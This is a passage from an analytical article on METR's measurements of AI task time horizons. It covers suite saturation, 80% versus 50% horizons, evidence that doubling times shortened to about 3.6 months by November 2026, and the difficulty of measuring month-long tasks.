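These long horizons are close to the limit of what the enlarged suite can measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as already nearly saturated. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

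In the enlarged suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. It relied on estimates for the other 26, and a shared error in those estimates would affect exactly the models whose results depart from the forecast.

Claude Opus 4.6's curve shows how little separates strong models. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which gives a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 60% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass 70%. Across 31 such tasks, the model with twice the horizon would pass about three more. A few badly written tasks, or a few that happen to suit one model, could produce a difference that large.

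When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR has also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without horizons, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

The 80% horizon avoids part of this problem because it is short enough for the suite to measure with many more tasks. At the old rate, the 80% horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to a little under an hour by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 112 days. Unreliable readings at the top of the scale are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the faster growth.

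The 80% horizon is still a noisy way to compare individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, longer than Claude Opus 4.6's, even though its 50% horizon is half as long as Opus 4.6's.

### The November 2026 result

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's newer and harder suite (TH2), which uses tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Extending the 212-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the date of the report gives a horizon of less than 8 hours.

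A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every 212 days. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons* estimated the same tenfold annual growth from the enlarged suite, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that can be scored) made up a large share of developers' spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no sign that this slowdown had begun.

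Combining results from different task suites can give a misleading doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours measured in November comes from harder tasks. Comparing the two gives only 1.2 doublings in nine and a half months, which looks slower than the old trend and seems to contradict METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. When METR changed only part of its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, so a switch to new and harder tasks could easily make the measured growth a doubling or two too low.

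The same problem makes Cotra's forecasts hard to score. In January 2026, she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She calculated that the old trend, continued from Claude Opus 4.5, would give somewhat less than 20 hours. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Both forecasts were about tasks like those in METR's older suite. The same models might have had longer horizons on those tasks, so a reading of 27 hours, though close to her first forecast, may not show that it was right.

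The November report is strong evidence that the seven-month rate no longer described tasks like METR's in 2026. The 27-hour figure alone would be much weaker evidence, because the seven-month rate gives about 17 hours when projected from Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Uncertainty in the human times is also too small to explain the change. It changed doubling times by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, while 3.6 months is almost 50% shorter than 212 days.

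### Work inside AI companies

Faster growth on METR's tasks need not mean equally fast growth in useful work. Epoch AI cautioned that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, so they also suit it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

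Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. Extending Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes from April to September, at one doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 8 hours instead of 26.7. That is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR had already found gaps of this size between software tasks and computer use, and a constant gap would not affect the doubling time.

Naam also reported, more importantly for the trend, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and METR's doubling time would be a poor guide to progress on messy work. But the test covered only four months at one company. Over that period, a horizon that doubles every 212 days grows 1.5-fold and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold. A modest change in the mix of work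 could hide the difference between those rates.

### What remains of the forecast

A one-month horizon also may not be measurable. Cotra argued that very long tasks differ in kind from short ones. Several people could not usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A day-long job, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and several people working in parallel may finish it sooner.

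METR's definition of a task excludes work that splits trivially into independent parts. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, there may be few true one-month tasks to put in a suite. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

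She also pointed out that AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the specifications were very precise. She thought that in March 2026 agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on work of this kind. The date on which AI reaches a one-month horizon therefore depends partly on how much planning is already included in the task description.

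The new data support the 212-day estimate as a description of 2019 to early 2025. Adding models from the following nine months changed the long-run doubling time by only 16 days. This support is limited because the fit still relies on the same horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nobody has measured those models on the newer suites. It also applies only to the average growth rate over the period. The later results make it more likely that the fast growth of 2024 was a real change of pace, which Kwa and colleagues could not tell from noise at the time.

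Within a year, time horizons were growing faster than the estimate had forecast. The horizon needs about 2.6 more doublings to go from 27 hours to 167 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Even if growth had slowed back to one doubling every 212 days in November 2026, it would get there around the end of May 2028, several months before the original forecast range begins.
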